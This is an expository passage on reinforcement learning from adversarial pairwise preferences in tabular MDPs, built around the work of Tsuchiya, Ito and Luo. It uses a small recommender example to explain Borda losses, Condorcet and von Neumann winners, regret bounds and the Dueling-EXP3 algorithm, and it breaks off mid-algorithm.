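# Reinforcement learning from adversarially chosen preferences in tabular Markov decision processes

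## What is the learning problem?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, or learner, acts in an environment over many steps and improves its behaviour from feedback. In the standard version, the feedback is a number, either a reward to collect or, with the sign flipped, a loss to avoid. In preference-based reinforcement learning, someone instead picks one of two options, and the learner finds out which was picked but not how good either was.

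Comparisons are useful where people choose more reliably than they score. For search engines, Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, observed that it is unclear how to turn a user's clicks into a statement such as "this page of results is worth 5.6", partly because users tend to click on the higher results whatever their relevance. An experiment that mixes two rankings on one page, however, shows fairly reliably which one the user prefers. Preferences can also change over time. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, mention film recommendation, where tastes follow daily and hourly viewing trends, and web search, where the relevance of a site can change unpredictably.

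In *Reinforcement Learning from Adversarial Preferences in Tabular MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) study both difficulties in an environment with states, where a comparison made now can affect which comparisons come next. They posted the paper in July 2025 and called their model a "preference-based MDP". In October 2026 they rewrote the paper under a new title, with stronger bounds, and renamed the model a "state-wise preference-based MDP" to distinguish it from models that compare whole sequences of events. They developed the formulation and the original analysis without generative AI. For the revision, they used AI tools, including GPT-6-Astra and Fable-5, to improve the lower bound and the regret bound of one of their two algorithms.

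### A recommender with three items and two screens

A tabular Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment with finitely many states and actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, regardless of what happened earlier. The learner interacts with the MDP in episodes of $H$ steps, each starting in the same state $s_0$.

Suppose a recommender shows a visitor two items, sees which one the visitor clicks, and then shows two more. It has $K=3$ items, which the literature calls arms, and a session lasts $H=2$ steps. An action is an ordered pair of arms, so there are $A=K^2=9$ actions, including the three that pair an arm with itself. The visitor starts in a neutral context. If the first pair contains arm 1, as five of the nine do, the visitor is bored at the second step; otherwise the visitor is engaged. Arm 1 might be clickbait, which people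 may well click on but which makes the next step worse.

The states in this example form layers: the starting context, then "bored" and "engaged", then an end state. Tsuchiya and colleagues assume such layers in general. The first and last layers have one state each, and every move leads from one layer to the next, so no episode visits a state twice. This assumption is without loss of generality, because any finite-horizon MDP can be put in this form by treating "state $s$ at step $h$" as a separate state, though this increases the number of states.

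A policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of choosing each action there. Let $\ell(s,a)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the loss of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $h(s)$ be the layer of $s$. The value function is the loss that the learner should expect from state $s$ to the end of the episode if it follows $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s;\ell)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=h(s)}^{H-1}\ell(s_k,a_k)\;\Big|\;s_{h(s)}=s,\ \pi\Big].$$

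Since this is a loss, lower values are better. The Q-function gives the learner's expected loss if it takes action $a$ now, whatever $\pi$ recommends, and follows $\pi$ from the next state on.

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a;\ell)=\ell(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s';\ell).$$

The loss of a pair is its Borda loss, which is one minus the average probability that its two arms beat an opponent drawn uniformly from all arms. Suppose that in one episode the visitor initially prefers arm 1 to each of the others with probability 0.65 and is indifferent between arms 2 and 3. An arm is taken to beat itself with probability 0.5, so arm 1 beats a random opponent with probability $(0.5+0.65+0.65)/3=0.6$. The pair (1,1) therefore has loss 0.4, and the same calculation gives (2,2) a loss of 0.55. A bored visitor is indifferent among all three arms, so every pair has loss 0.5. An engaged visitor prefers arm 2 to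 each of the others with probability 0.95, so (2,2) has loss 0.2.

Let $\pi$ be the policy that always shows (2,2). Its value at the start is $0.55+0.2=0.75$. If the first screen shows (1,1) instead and the rest of the policy stays the same, the Q-value is $0.4+0.5=0.9$. Arm 1 is better on the first screen but worse over the whole session, so a learner that looked only at the first screen would wrongly choose it.

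The last piece of vocabulary is the occupancy measure, the probability that an episode under $\pi$ passes through state $s$ and takes action $a$ there:

$$q^{\pi}(s,a)=\Pr\big[\text{the episode visits } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ there}\;\big|\;\pi,P\big].$$

Summing over actions gives $q^{\pi}(s)$, the probability of visiting $s$ at all. A recommender that draws its first pair uniformly reaches "bored" with probability 5/9 and "engaged" with probability 4/9. Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. The probability of being in a state has to equal the probability of arriving there from the layer before:

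$$\sum_a q(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,q(s',a').$$

Conversely, any nonnegative table that satisfies these equations and has total probability one at the start belongs to some policy. That policy is given by $\pi(a\mid s)=q(s,a)/q(s)$ wherever $q(s)$ is positive.

The point of this notion is that it makes the expected loss of an episode linear:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0;\ell)=\sum_{s,a}q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\ell(s,a).$$

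If the recommender shows (1,1) or (2,2) with equal probability on the first screen and (2,2) on the second, its expected loss is 0.825, halfway between 0.9 and 0.75. In *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Zimin and Neu used this identity to turn choosing a policy into choosing a point $q$ in a convex set, a problem online learning already had good tools for.

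### The protocol

Each episode $t$ has a preference function $p_t(s,i,j)$, which gives the probability that arm $i$ beats arm $j$ in state $s$. The only condition on it is that $p_t(s,i,j)=1-p_t(s,j,i)$, so $p_t(s,i,i)=1/2$. Preferences may differ between states and between episodes, and they may be cyclic. The interaction over $T$ episodes goes as follows.

1. Before learning starts, an adversary fixes the whole sequence of preference functions $p_1,\dots,p_T$.
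2. At the start of episode $t$ the learner commits to a policy $\pi_t$, using whatever it saw in earlier episodes.
3. In the current state $s$ the learner draws an ordered pair $(i,j)$ from $\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)$.
4. It sees a single bit, which is 1 (arm $i$ won) with probability $p_t(s,i,j)$ and 0 (arm $j$ won) otherwise.
5. It incurs the loss $\ell_t(s,(i,j))$ and does not see it.
6. The environment draws the next state from $P(\cdot\mid s,(i,j))$, and the learner returns to step 3 until it has made $H$ comparisons.

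After a thousand sessions, the recommender has received two thousand bits of preference feedback but has not observed any losses. It can only estimate how well it has been doing from which option won each comparison.

The next state depends on the pair, not on the winner, so in the example the visitor becomes bored because arm 1 was on the screen, whether or not they clicked on it. A service in which the click decides what comes next (the visitor opens the film and watches it) needs a richer model. A policy of this kind looks only at the current state, so the first click of a session cannot influence the second screen and can help only in later sessions.

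The transition probabilities $P$ stay the same throughout. Tsuchiya and colleagues study both a learner that knows $P$ and one that has to estimate it as it learns.

### Regret

With preferences that change at will, no learner can promise a small loss, since the adversary might make every option mediocre. Online learning therefore measures a learner against a benchmark that faced the same sequence. Write $v_t(\pi)=V^{\pi}(s_0;\ell_t)$ for the expected loss of policy $\pi$ in episode $t$. The regret after $T$ episodes is

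$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t(\pi_t)-\min_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t(\pi).$$

The first sum is the learner's expected loss under the policies it used. The second is the loss of the best single policy in hindsight, chosen with knowledge of all $T$ preference functions and played in every episode. Because the total loss is linear in the occupancy measure, some deterministic policy always achieves this minimum loss. The recommender chooses from nine pairs in each of three contexts, so its benchmark is the best of $9^3=729$ deterministic policies.

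Each step has a loss of at most one, so regret never exceeds $HT$. A useful guarantee grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Such guarantees bound the expected regret over the learner's random choices and the clicks it sees.

The benchmark ignores everything that happened earlier in the episode, but this doesn't weaken it when losses add up over steps. Only the occupancy measure matters for such losses, and any policy that remembers the episode's earlier states and actions has the same occupancy measure as some policy that doesn't. Ignoring history may weaken the benchmark under preference models in which the user compares entire histories, as Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*.

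The benchmark's main weakness is that its policy cannot change between episodes. Suppose preferences follow a three-session cycle. In the first session, arm 1 always beats the other two arms in every context, and those two tie. Arm 2 is the favourite in the second session, and arm 3 in the third. Showing the session's favourite beside itself has loss 1/6, and showing either of the other arms beside itself has loss 2/3. Over a full cycle every pair averages $(1/6+2/3+2/3)/3=1/2$ per step, so all 729 rules lose an average of one unit per session. A recommender given each session's favourite in advance could lose only 1/3 of a unit per session. But a recommender that ignores all clicks and draws its pairs at random also loses one unit per session on average, so its expected regret is zero after any whole number of cycles.

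Low regret means that no single policy would have done much better than the learner. The learner's loss is therefore low when some fixed policy does well, but it can be high when none does. Low regret also does not guarantee good performance in any particular episode, because a learner may serve some visitors badly for a long time and still have low average regret.

### What an oblivious adversary can and cannot do

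The word "adversary" mainly means that there are no statistical assumptions, and it need not imply malice. Zimin and Neu study losses that change between episodes in the same way. They attribute the changes to a hidden part of the environment that evolves regardless of what the learner does, and give nature as an example of such an adversary. For the recommender, this hidden part could be the season, the news, or what the visitors' friends are watching.

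An adversary is oblivious if it fixes the entire sequence in advance. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) write the loss in round $t$ as a function $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ of the player's actions so far. Under their definition, the adversary is oblivious if $f_t$ depends only on the current action $x_t$.

The regret guarantee must hold for every sequence of preferences the adversary could choose, including one designed with knowledge of the learner's source code. Preferences may reverse from one episode to the next, and they may differ between states, such as the first and second screens. The adversary may even set every preference probability between different arms to 0 or 1, which fixes the outcome of each possible comparison in advance. However, it cannot react to the learner's coin flips, the pairs shown or the resulting clicks, and it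 cannot change the transition probabilities. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) allows a stronger adversary, whose choice for episode $t$ may depend on the learner's randomness in all earlier episodes.

Assuming an oblivious adversary is partly a convenience, because the best policy in hindsight is then one fixed policy that does not depend on the learner's random choices. A better reason is that the standard definition of regret becomes hard to interpret when the adversary reacts to the learner. Arora and colleagues argue that it then compares the learner with an impossible player, who makes different choices while the adversary keeps responding to the learner's original ones.

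In an example from their proof, the adversary looks only at the player's first action. If that action is $y$, every later loss is 1 regardless of what the player does next; otherwise, every later loss is 0. A player who opens with $y$ has zero regret despite these losses, because all actions are equally bad from the second round on. Had the player opened with a different action and kept playing it, the loss would have been zero. Arora and colleagues propose "policy regret", which accounts for how the adversary reacts to the player's choices. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every reactive adversary. Sublinear policy regret is possible if the adversary remembers only a bounded number of past rounds. The player then repeats each action for a block of rounds, so that earlier actions drop out of the adversary's memory.

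For recommenders, obliviousness is probably the hardest part of the model to defend. The states capture how a visitor responds within a session, but not how a daily visitor's taste for arm 2 grows because the system keeps showing it. The assumption suits a stream of different visitors, or a visitor whose tastes follow outside events, much better than it suits one person who uses the system for a long time.

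### Three kinds of feedback

Research on learning from preferences often asks the judge to compare two whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), a human teacher looks at two stretches of behaviour and marks one as better or both as equal. Each stretch is produced by taking ordinary single actions. In the state-wise model, the learner follows only one trajectory, and the pair shown to the judge is itself the action that takes the learner to the next state.

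| Feedback | What the learner chooses | What it sees | In the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reward (or loss) at each step | One action per state | H numbers per episode | A satisfaction score after each screen |
| Comparison of two arms at each step | One ordered pair of arms per state | H bits per episode | A click on each screen |
| Comparison of two trajectories | One arm per state, for each of two policies | One verdict per two trajectories | A verdict on which of two sessions was better |

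### Dueling bandits with states

The state-wise model joins two older lines of work. The first is the dueling bandit, which Yue and Joachims introduced for search engines. The learner can only compare two points at a time, and the goal is to stop showing users results that are clearly worse than the best available. Their points were ranking functions in a continuous space, and they assumed that each point has a hidden value, with the better of two points more likely to win. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, treated the version with finitely many arms. Saha and colleagues later dropped the hidden value and let an oblivious adversary choose an arbitrary preference matrix for every round. None of these models has states, so the learner's choice of pair does not affect where the next round begins.

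The second line of work studies MDPs with adversarial losses. Zimin and Neu also use a layered, episodic MDP with changing losses and compare the learner with the best fixed policy. Their learner knows the transition probabilities and sees the loss of every action it takes. Jin and colleagues also let the learner see these losses, but it does not initially know the transition probabilities.

Tsuchiya and colleagues combine the second protocol with the first kind of feedback. With a single state and a single step, their model is the adversarial dueling bandit of Saha and colleagues. If the learner could observe its losses, the model would be an ordinary MDP with adversarial losses. The combination creates a difficulty that neither of these models has. In a dueling bandit, a comparison made to gain information leads to at most one bad round. In the recommender, the learner must show arm 1 on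 the first screen to find out how it fares there, and every session in which it does so continues with a bored visitor.

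## What counts as a good policy when preferences can be cyclic?

Regret compares losses, so judging one policy better than another requires turning the click probabilities into a score for each arm. The Borda score is one of several reasonable ways to do this. These scores agree when a single hidden value per arm explains all the choices, but can otherwise disagree sharply. Tsuchiya and colleagues allow any preferences, so their choice of score is part of the problem's definition.

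For now, take one state in one episode, and write $p(i,j)$ for the probability that arm $i$ beats arm $j$ there.

### Hidden values and where they fail

Suppose each arm $i$ has a utility $u_i$, a number for how good it is, and that a larger gap in utility makes the better arm more likely to win:

$$p(i,j)=F(u_i-u_j).$$

Here $F$ is an increasing function with $F(0)=1/2$. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, $p(i,j)=e^{u_i}/(e^{u_i}+e^{u_j})$.

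When preferences come from utilities, the best arm is the one with the highest utility. It beats every other arm more than half the time and also has the highest average win rate, so it hardly matters how one defines "best". Yue and Joachims assumed hidden utilities of this kind. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) recounts how later authors who dropped this assumption borrowed their definitions of the winner from voting theory and game theory.

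Group preferences can be cyclic even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three visitors rank three arms 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two of the three prefer arm 1 to arm 2, two prefer arm 2 to arm 3, and two prefer arm 3 to arm 1. No three numbers can represent these majority preferences, because they would have to satisfy $u_1>u_2>u_3>u_1$. This is Condorcet's paradox. A single person can also have cyclic preferences, for instance by comparing options on three features and choosing whichever is better on two of them. Colaço Carr and colleagues trace this example to a 1954 paper by May. Language models also produce cycles when researchers ask them for many pairwise choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as a mixture of several orderings, each coherent.

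Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward function can match the majority preference on every pair of responses if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They then modeled three or more judges ranking $n$ responses at random, with higher-utility responses tending to rank higher. In this model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as $n$ grows.

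That result is about long menus, and cycles are much rarer in short ones. If three visitors rank three items uniformly at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations are cyclic, or about 6%. In a long menu, the cycle may involve only mediocre options, so it matters more whether some option beats all the others. In the same model, the probability that one does also goes to zero, but far more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three visitors. Real data can also lack such an option. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, built a preference matrix from a Microsoft web-search dataset and found no arm that beat every other.

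### One cyclic matrix, two different winners

Suppose on the first screen, visitors prefer arm 1 to arm 2 with probability 0.9, arm 2 to arm 3 with probability 0.8, and arm 3 to arm 1 with probability 0.6. Each row below gives one arm's probability of beating each opponent, followed by two scores explained in the next paragraphs.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Borda score | von Neumann weight |
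|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Arm 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.467 | 0.125 |
| Arm 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.500 |

Visitors who each rank the items consistently could not produce a cycle this strong. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences "1 over 2", "2 over 3" and "3 over 1", so across a population of rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.3, so some visitors must have cyclic tastes or attend to different features depending on which two items they see. The state-wise model permits such preferences.

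The most natural definition of "best" is a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm with probability above 1/2. This matrix has none, because each arm loses one of its two contests. The condition is even harder to satisfy with an adversary, because preferences change from episode to episode and the same arm would have to remain the winner throughout. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) makes this assumption in one of its two settings, where some arm beats or ties every other arm in every round. Saha and colleagues had rejected the assumption, arguing that an adversary who must always favour the same arm is hardly adversarial.

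The Borda score does not require an arm to win every contest. It averages the arm's chances against all $K$ arms, itself included:

$$B(i)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(i,j).$$

For arm 1 this is $(0.5+0.9+0.4)/3=0.600$, and the same calculation gives 0.467 for arm 2 and 0.433 for arm 3. Arm 1 is the Borda winner because its large win over arm 2 outweighs its narrow loss to arm 3.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed another way out, which is to let the winner be a lottery over arms. A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities $w(1),\dots,w(K)$ such that an arm drawn from them wins at least half the time against any fixed opponent:

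$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}w(i)\,p(i,j)\ \ge\ \frac12\qquad\text{for every arm } j.$$

Social choice theorists call the same object a maximal lottery. One always exists, as can be shown with a game in which two players each secretly pick an arm and the preference matrix gives their probabilities of winning. The game is symmetric, so neither player has an advantage when both play optimally. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player therefore has a randomised strategy that wins with probability at least 1/2 against any opponent, and this strategy is a maximal lottery. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always picks it.

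In the cyclic matrix, the lottery must have an even chance of winning against each of the three arms. Against arm 1, arm 2's chance of winning is 0.4 below even and arm 3's is 0.1 above, so arm 3 needs four times the weight of arm 2. Against arm 2, arm 1's chance is 0.4 above even and arm 3's is 0.3 below, so arm 1 needs three quarters of the weight of arm 3. The weights of arms 1, 2 and 3 are therefore in the ratio 3 : 1 : 4, or 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5.

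So the von Neumann winner favours arm 3, the arm with the lowest Borda score. Only arm 2 beats arm 3 more than half the time, and an opponent who relied on arm 2 would lose to arm 1 nine times in ten. Each criterion's choice also does poorly under the other criterion. Always showing arm 1, the Borda winner, loses 60% of the time to a rival who always shows arm 3. The von Neumann lottery ties with every arm, so its average Borda score is exactly 0.5, no better than choosing an arm at random.

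The Borda and von Neumann criteria disagree because they use different opponents. Borda compares a policy with a typical item from the catalogue, while von Neumann compares it with the item it does worst against. There is some reason to use Borda for a recommender whose screens should compare well with what it might otherwise have shown. The worst-case opponent is more of a concern for a search engine whose competitor can choose its own results in response.

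The Borda and von Neumann winners often agree on real data. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) compared definitions of the winner on preference matrices built from ranking data and found that these two overlapped about 78% of the time. This measure of agreement is generous because it counts any arm with positive probability in the lottery as a von Neumann winner. By this measure, the two criteria would also agree on the cyclic matrix above.

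### The rest of the menu

Borda scores have a well-known weakness that can appear even without a cycle. Suppose 51% of visitors rank arm 1 first, the other 49% rank it last, and 90% of each group prefer arm 2 to arm 3. Then $p(1,2)=p(1,3)=0.51$ and $p(2,3)=0.9$.

| | Beats 1 | Beats 2 | Beats 3 | Score with arm 3 on the menu | Score without arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.507 | 0.505 |
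| Arm 2 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.630 | 0.495 |
| Arm 3 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.363 | – |

Arm 1 is the Condorcet winner, yet arm 2 has by far the highest Borda score. If the recommender drops arm 3 from its catalogue, arm 1 comes out ahead. Nobody has changed their mind about arms 1 and 2, and the item that decided between them was one that hardly anyone wanted. (The majorities here contain no cycle, but no utility fits the probabilities either. Arm 1 would need a higher utility than arm 2 to win their contest, and a lower one to do so much worse against arm 3.)

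Jamieson and colleagues would defend Borda's choice in this case. In their example, users choose between T-shirt designs. One design beats each of the others with probability 0.51, while a second loses narrowly to the first but always beats the rest. They think the second design should obviously win. The matrix above gives this view some support, since arm 2 comes last for only about one visitor in twenty, while arm 1 comes last for almost half. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda tends to reward broadly acceptable options and mark down polarising ones, at the risk of favouring bland options over distinctive ones.

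The T-shirt argument assumes that the other designs are worth beating. If most of the catalogue is shirts that nobody would print, beating them all is little evidence that a design is good. A probability of 0.9 means that nine choices in ten favour one design, but the people choosing may not care much which one they get.

Duplicate arms cause a sharper version of the same problem. If a second copy of arm 3, tied with the original, is added to the cyclic matrix, arms 1 and 2 both have a Borda score of 0.55. A third copy puts arm 2 ahead by 0.60 to 0.52, because each copy is another opponent that arm 2 usually beats and arm 1 usually doesn't. Yet visitors prefer arm 1 to arm 2 nine times in ten. Dudík and colleagues made this objection to Borda winners when they proposed the von Neumann winner, which is immune to exact copies. More precisely, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*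 (2026) states that the lottery divides an arm's probability among its copies and leaves all other probabilities unchanged.

But the von Neumann winner also depends on which alternatives are available. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example with three voters, two of whom prefer the first alternative to the second. When only these two are available, the von Neumann winner gives the second probability 0. Adding a third alternative that completes a cycle raises that probability to 1/3. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding an approximate duplicate of an alternative can also change the lottery, however close the duplicate is to the original.

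Of the criteria considered here, only Condorcet's ensures that adding a new arm never turns an arm that was already losing to another into the winner. The new arm can still beat the old Condorcet winner, and often there is no Condorcet winner.

Small errors in the probabilities also matter, and Borda is less sensitive to them. Distinguishing a win probability of 0.51 from an even chance takes roughly ten thousand comparisons, and which arm is the Condorcet winner can depend on that difference. The von Neumann lottery can also change abruptly. If $p(3,1)$ in the cyclic matrix is lowered from 0.6 to 0.501, the lottery gives arm 3 a weight of about 0.57. Lowering it by another 0.002 makes arm 1 the Condorcet winner and gives it all the weight, while the Borda scores of arms 1 and 3 change by less than 0.001.

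### Turning scores into losses

The case for Borda in a learning problem is mostly practical, and none of this makes it the right answer to what people collectively want. Every preference matrix has a Borda winner, because a set of $K$ scores always has a maximum. Many systems may also already rank by Borda score without anyone having chosen it, since *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that fitting Bradley–Terry utilities to comparisons from judges who disagree ranks the options this way.

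The decisive property is that the score is linear in the preference probabilities. If $B_t(s,i)$ is the score of arm $i$ at state $s$ in episode $t$, the Borda loss of a pair is

$$\ell_t(s,(i,j))=1-\frac{B_t(s,i)+B_t(s,j)}{2}.$$

Because the score is linear in the preference matrix, an arm's average score over all episodes equals its score under the average matrix. "The best arm in hindsight" therefore has a clear meaning even if the best arm changes from episode to episode. Condorcet winners don't average like this, because arm 1 can win in one episode and arm 2 in the next, with neither winning in both. Linearity also makes the score easy to estimate without bias, because the expected result of a duel against a randomly drawn opponent equals the arm's score.

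The Borda loss also suits an MDP because, once the adversary has fixed the preferences, every pair at every state has a definite loss, whatever the learner does. The regret that Dudík and colleagues use for von Neumann winners also copes with changing preferences, but it measures how often a fixed policy would have beaten the arms the learner chose. The benchmark's score then depends on the learner's behaviour, so the problem is no longer an MDP with losses fixed in advance. Tsuchiya and colleagues say that their guarantees are specific to Borda scores, and they leave Condorcet and von Neumann winners to future work.

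Saha and colleagues first define the score as an arm's average over the other $K-1$ arms, but for their analysis they include the arm's comparison with itself and divide by $K$. Both versions give the same winner, but the second multiplies the differences between arms' scores by $(K-1)/K$. It also keeps the loss away from 0 and 1. An arm that always beats the others still has only a 1/2 chance against itself, so with three arms every pair's loss is between 1/6 and 5/6.

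Averaging the two arms is a more substantial choice. It makes the best pair the best arm shown twice, which would be odd for a recommender to display but mathematically means that the system has stopped experimenting. An alternative is to judge a pair by its better arm alone. Hilgendorf calls this "weak regret" and recommends it where a poor second option does no harm because the user ignores it. Averaging suits cases where one bad item makes the whole screen worse. The choice also affects learning, because in a problem without states, a learner judged only on its better arm could use the other slot for experiments without adding to its regret.

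### The best first screen is not the best policy

To add a cycle to the recommender example, we make the first-screen preferences follow the cyclic matrix and leave the rest unchanged.

| First screen | Loss now | Next state | Best loss there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.400 | bored | 0.5 | 0.900 |
| (2,2) | 0.533 | engaged | 0.2 | 0.733 |
| (3,3) | 0.567 | engaged | 0.2 | 0.767 |

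As in the earlier version, arm 1 is the best arm on the first screen but the wrong choice for the session. Here even arm 3, the worst on the first screen, does better than arm 1. Mixed pairs don't help, because any pair containing arm 1 still leads to boredom and (2,3) comes to 0.75. So the best policy shows (2,2) on the first screen and again to the engaged visitor.

A good policy in this model therefore minimises the sum of Borda losses over the session, and need not show the Borda winner at each state. A visitor who clicks on arm 1 is choosing only between the two items on the screen, so the comparison gives no information about how showing that pair affects the rest of the session.

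### What the losses cannot compare

The definition has another consequence, which is not among the results of Tsuchiya and colleagues but follows in one line. For every pair of arms, $p_t(s,i,j)+p_t(s,j,i)=1$, so the average score at any state is

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}B_t(s,i)=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}p_t(s,i,j)=\frac12.$$

This holds at every state in every episode, whatever the adversary does. A learner that draws its pairs uniformly has an expected loss of $H/2$ per episode. The best arm scores at least the average, so the lowest loss available at any state is at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when all the arms have the same score.

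The loss of 0.5 in "bored" therefore reflects the visitor's indifference among the items, not the boredom. If the visitor were delighted with all three, every duel would still be even and every pair would still have a loss of 0.5, so neither the duels nor the loss can distinguish a state where every option is equally good from one where every option is equally bad.

The optimal policy can even send a visitor to the worse of two pages. Suppose one choice on the first screen leads to a page of three superb films that the visitor likes equally, and another leads to a page with one tolerable film and two unwatchable ones. Showing any of the superb films has a loss of 1/2, while showing the tolerable film has a loss of 1/6 if the visitor always picks it over the other two. If both choices on the first screen have equal losses, the optimal policy leads to the page with the tolerable film, because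 the visitor prefers that film to the others on its page.

Replacing Borda with another criterion would not fix this, since the comparisons lack the necessary information. Suppose utilities exist, and arm $i$ has value $u(s,i)$ at state $s$. Adding a constant $c(s)$ to the value of every arm at that state leaves the differences $u(s,i)-u(s,j)$ unchanged, along with every click probability, so no amount of such data can reveal $c(s)$. The von Neumann criterion, applied at each state separately, has the same problem because the best win rate that a lottery can guarantee is 1/2 at every state.

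Adding a term $c(s)$ that depends only on the state to the loss doesn't affect regret in a dueling bandit, because there is only one state. In an MDP, the effect depends on the transitions. If the true loss at each state is $\ell_t(s,a)+c(s)$, the value of a policy $\pi$ changes by $\sum_s q^{\pi}(s)\,c(s)$, where $q^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability of visiting $s$. If the pair shown doesn't influence the next state, $q^{\pi}(s)$ is the same for every policy, so the extra term cancels out of the regret. If it does, as in the recommender, the term can change which policy is best.

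Someone who can say that an engaged visitor is better off than a bored one has to add that information separately, for instance as a fixed penalty on the "bored" state. Other kinds of comparison can supply it. In the Markov decision contests of Colaço Carr and colleagues, a preference applies to two state-action pairs whose states may differ, so a judge could prefer arm 3 shown to an engaged visitor over arm 1 shown to a bored one. A judge who compares two whole sessions also weighs the states each session passed through.

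## Why do comparisons cost more than observed rewards?

The recommender never sees its own losses, and the preferences it faces may change arbitrarily from session to session. A learner that does see its losses can keep its regret to order $\sqrt T$ against the same kind of adversary. With comparisons and Borda losses, the best possible rate is $T^{2/3}$ when there are three or more arms, even if there is only one state and the preferences never change.

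### When the learner sees its losses

The learner that Zimin and Neu study, which knows the transitions, sees only the losses of the actions it takes and has to estimate the others. If $q_t$ is the occupancy measure of its policy in episode $t$, then

$$\hat\ell_t(s,a)=\frac{\ell_t(s,a)}{q_t(s,a)}\ \text{ if the episode visits } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ there,}\qquad \hat\ell_t(s,a)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

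Dividing by the probability makes the estimate correct on average, because if the learner takes an action in one episode out of ten, the loss observed in that episode is multiplied by ten. For the next episode, the algorithm picks an occupancy measure that has a low estimated loss but is close to the current one. The learning rate $\eta$ controls how much the occupancy measure can change after one episode.

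Actions that the learner rarely takes have very large estimates on the few occasions when it takes them, which might seem to ruin the method. But the regret bound depends on the squares of the estimates, each weighted by the probability of the action. The expected square is $\ell_t(s,a)^2/q_t(s,a)$, so the weight cancels the denominator, and each of the $SA$ state-action pairs adds at most 1 per episode however rare it is. Zimin and Neu obtain

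$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le \eta SAT+\frac{H\log(SA/H)}{\eta},$$

and the best choice of $\eta$ turns this into $2\sqrt{HSAT\log(SA/H)}$. The algorithm never takes an action just to learn about it, since its ordinary play supplies all the information it needs. For a recommender with three contexts, nine pairs and two screens, the bound after a million sessions is about 23,700, or 0.024 per session.

No algorithm can do much better. Zimin and Neu stated a lower bound of $0.04\sqrt{HSAT}$ and outlined an environment for proving it. Tsuchiya and colleagues proved a bound of this order for $H\ge3$ and $A\ge5$ in the September 2025 version of their paper. In their environment, the next state is random and doesn't depend on the learner's action. Each state is therefore a separate bandit problem, where actions affect only the immediate loss, and the learner visits it about $T'=HT/S$ times. At each state,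 one of the $A$ actions has an expected loss $\varepsilon$ lower than the others.

Detecting a difference of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries of each action, so finding the better action takes about $A/\varepsilon^2$ tries. Each try of a wrong action loses $\varepsilon$, so the search loses about $A/\varepsilon$. A learner that never finds the better action loses about $\varepsilon T'$ instead. The two losses both equal $\sqrt{AT'}$ when $\varepsilon=\sqrt{A/T'}$, and summing over the $S$ states gives $S\sqrt{AT'}=\sqrt{HSAT}$.

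In the one-state, one-step case, the benchmark for $K$ arms is $\sqrt{KT}$. There are $K^2$ pairs, but the best pair is always a single arm shown twice, so a learner that observed its losses could ignore the mixed pairs and treat the problem as an ordinary bandit with $K$ actions. This doesn't work when the learner observes only comparisons, because the result of a duel between an arm and itself is a coin flip, which carries no information about the arm.

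### How Dueling-EXP3 learns from duels

Saha and colleagues adapted EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandits with adversarial losses, to the one-state problem with arbitrary preferences. Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, maintains a probability $q_t(i)$ of drawing arm $i$ in round $t$, which starts at $1/K$ for every arm. Each round proceeds as follows.

1. It draws two arms, $i$ and $j$, independently from $q_t$. They may turn out to be the same arm.
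2. It shows the pair and sees $o_t$, which is 1 if $i$ wins and 0 if $j$ wins.
3. It estimates the Borda score of arm $i$ as $\hat B_t(i)=\dfrac{o_t}{K\,q_t(i)\,q_t(j)}$ and sets the estimates for all other arms to zero.
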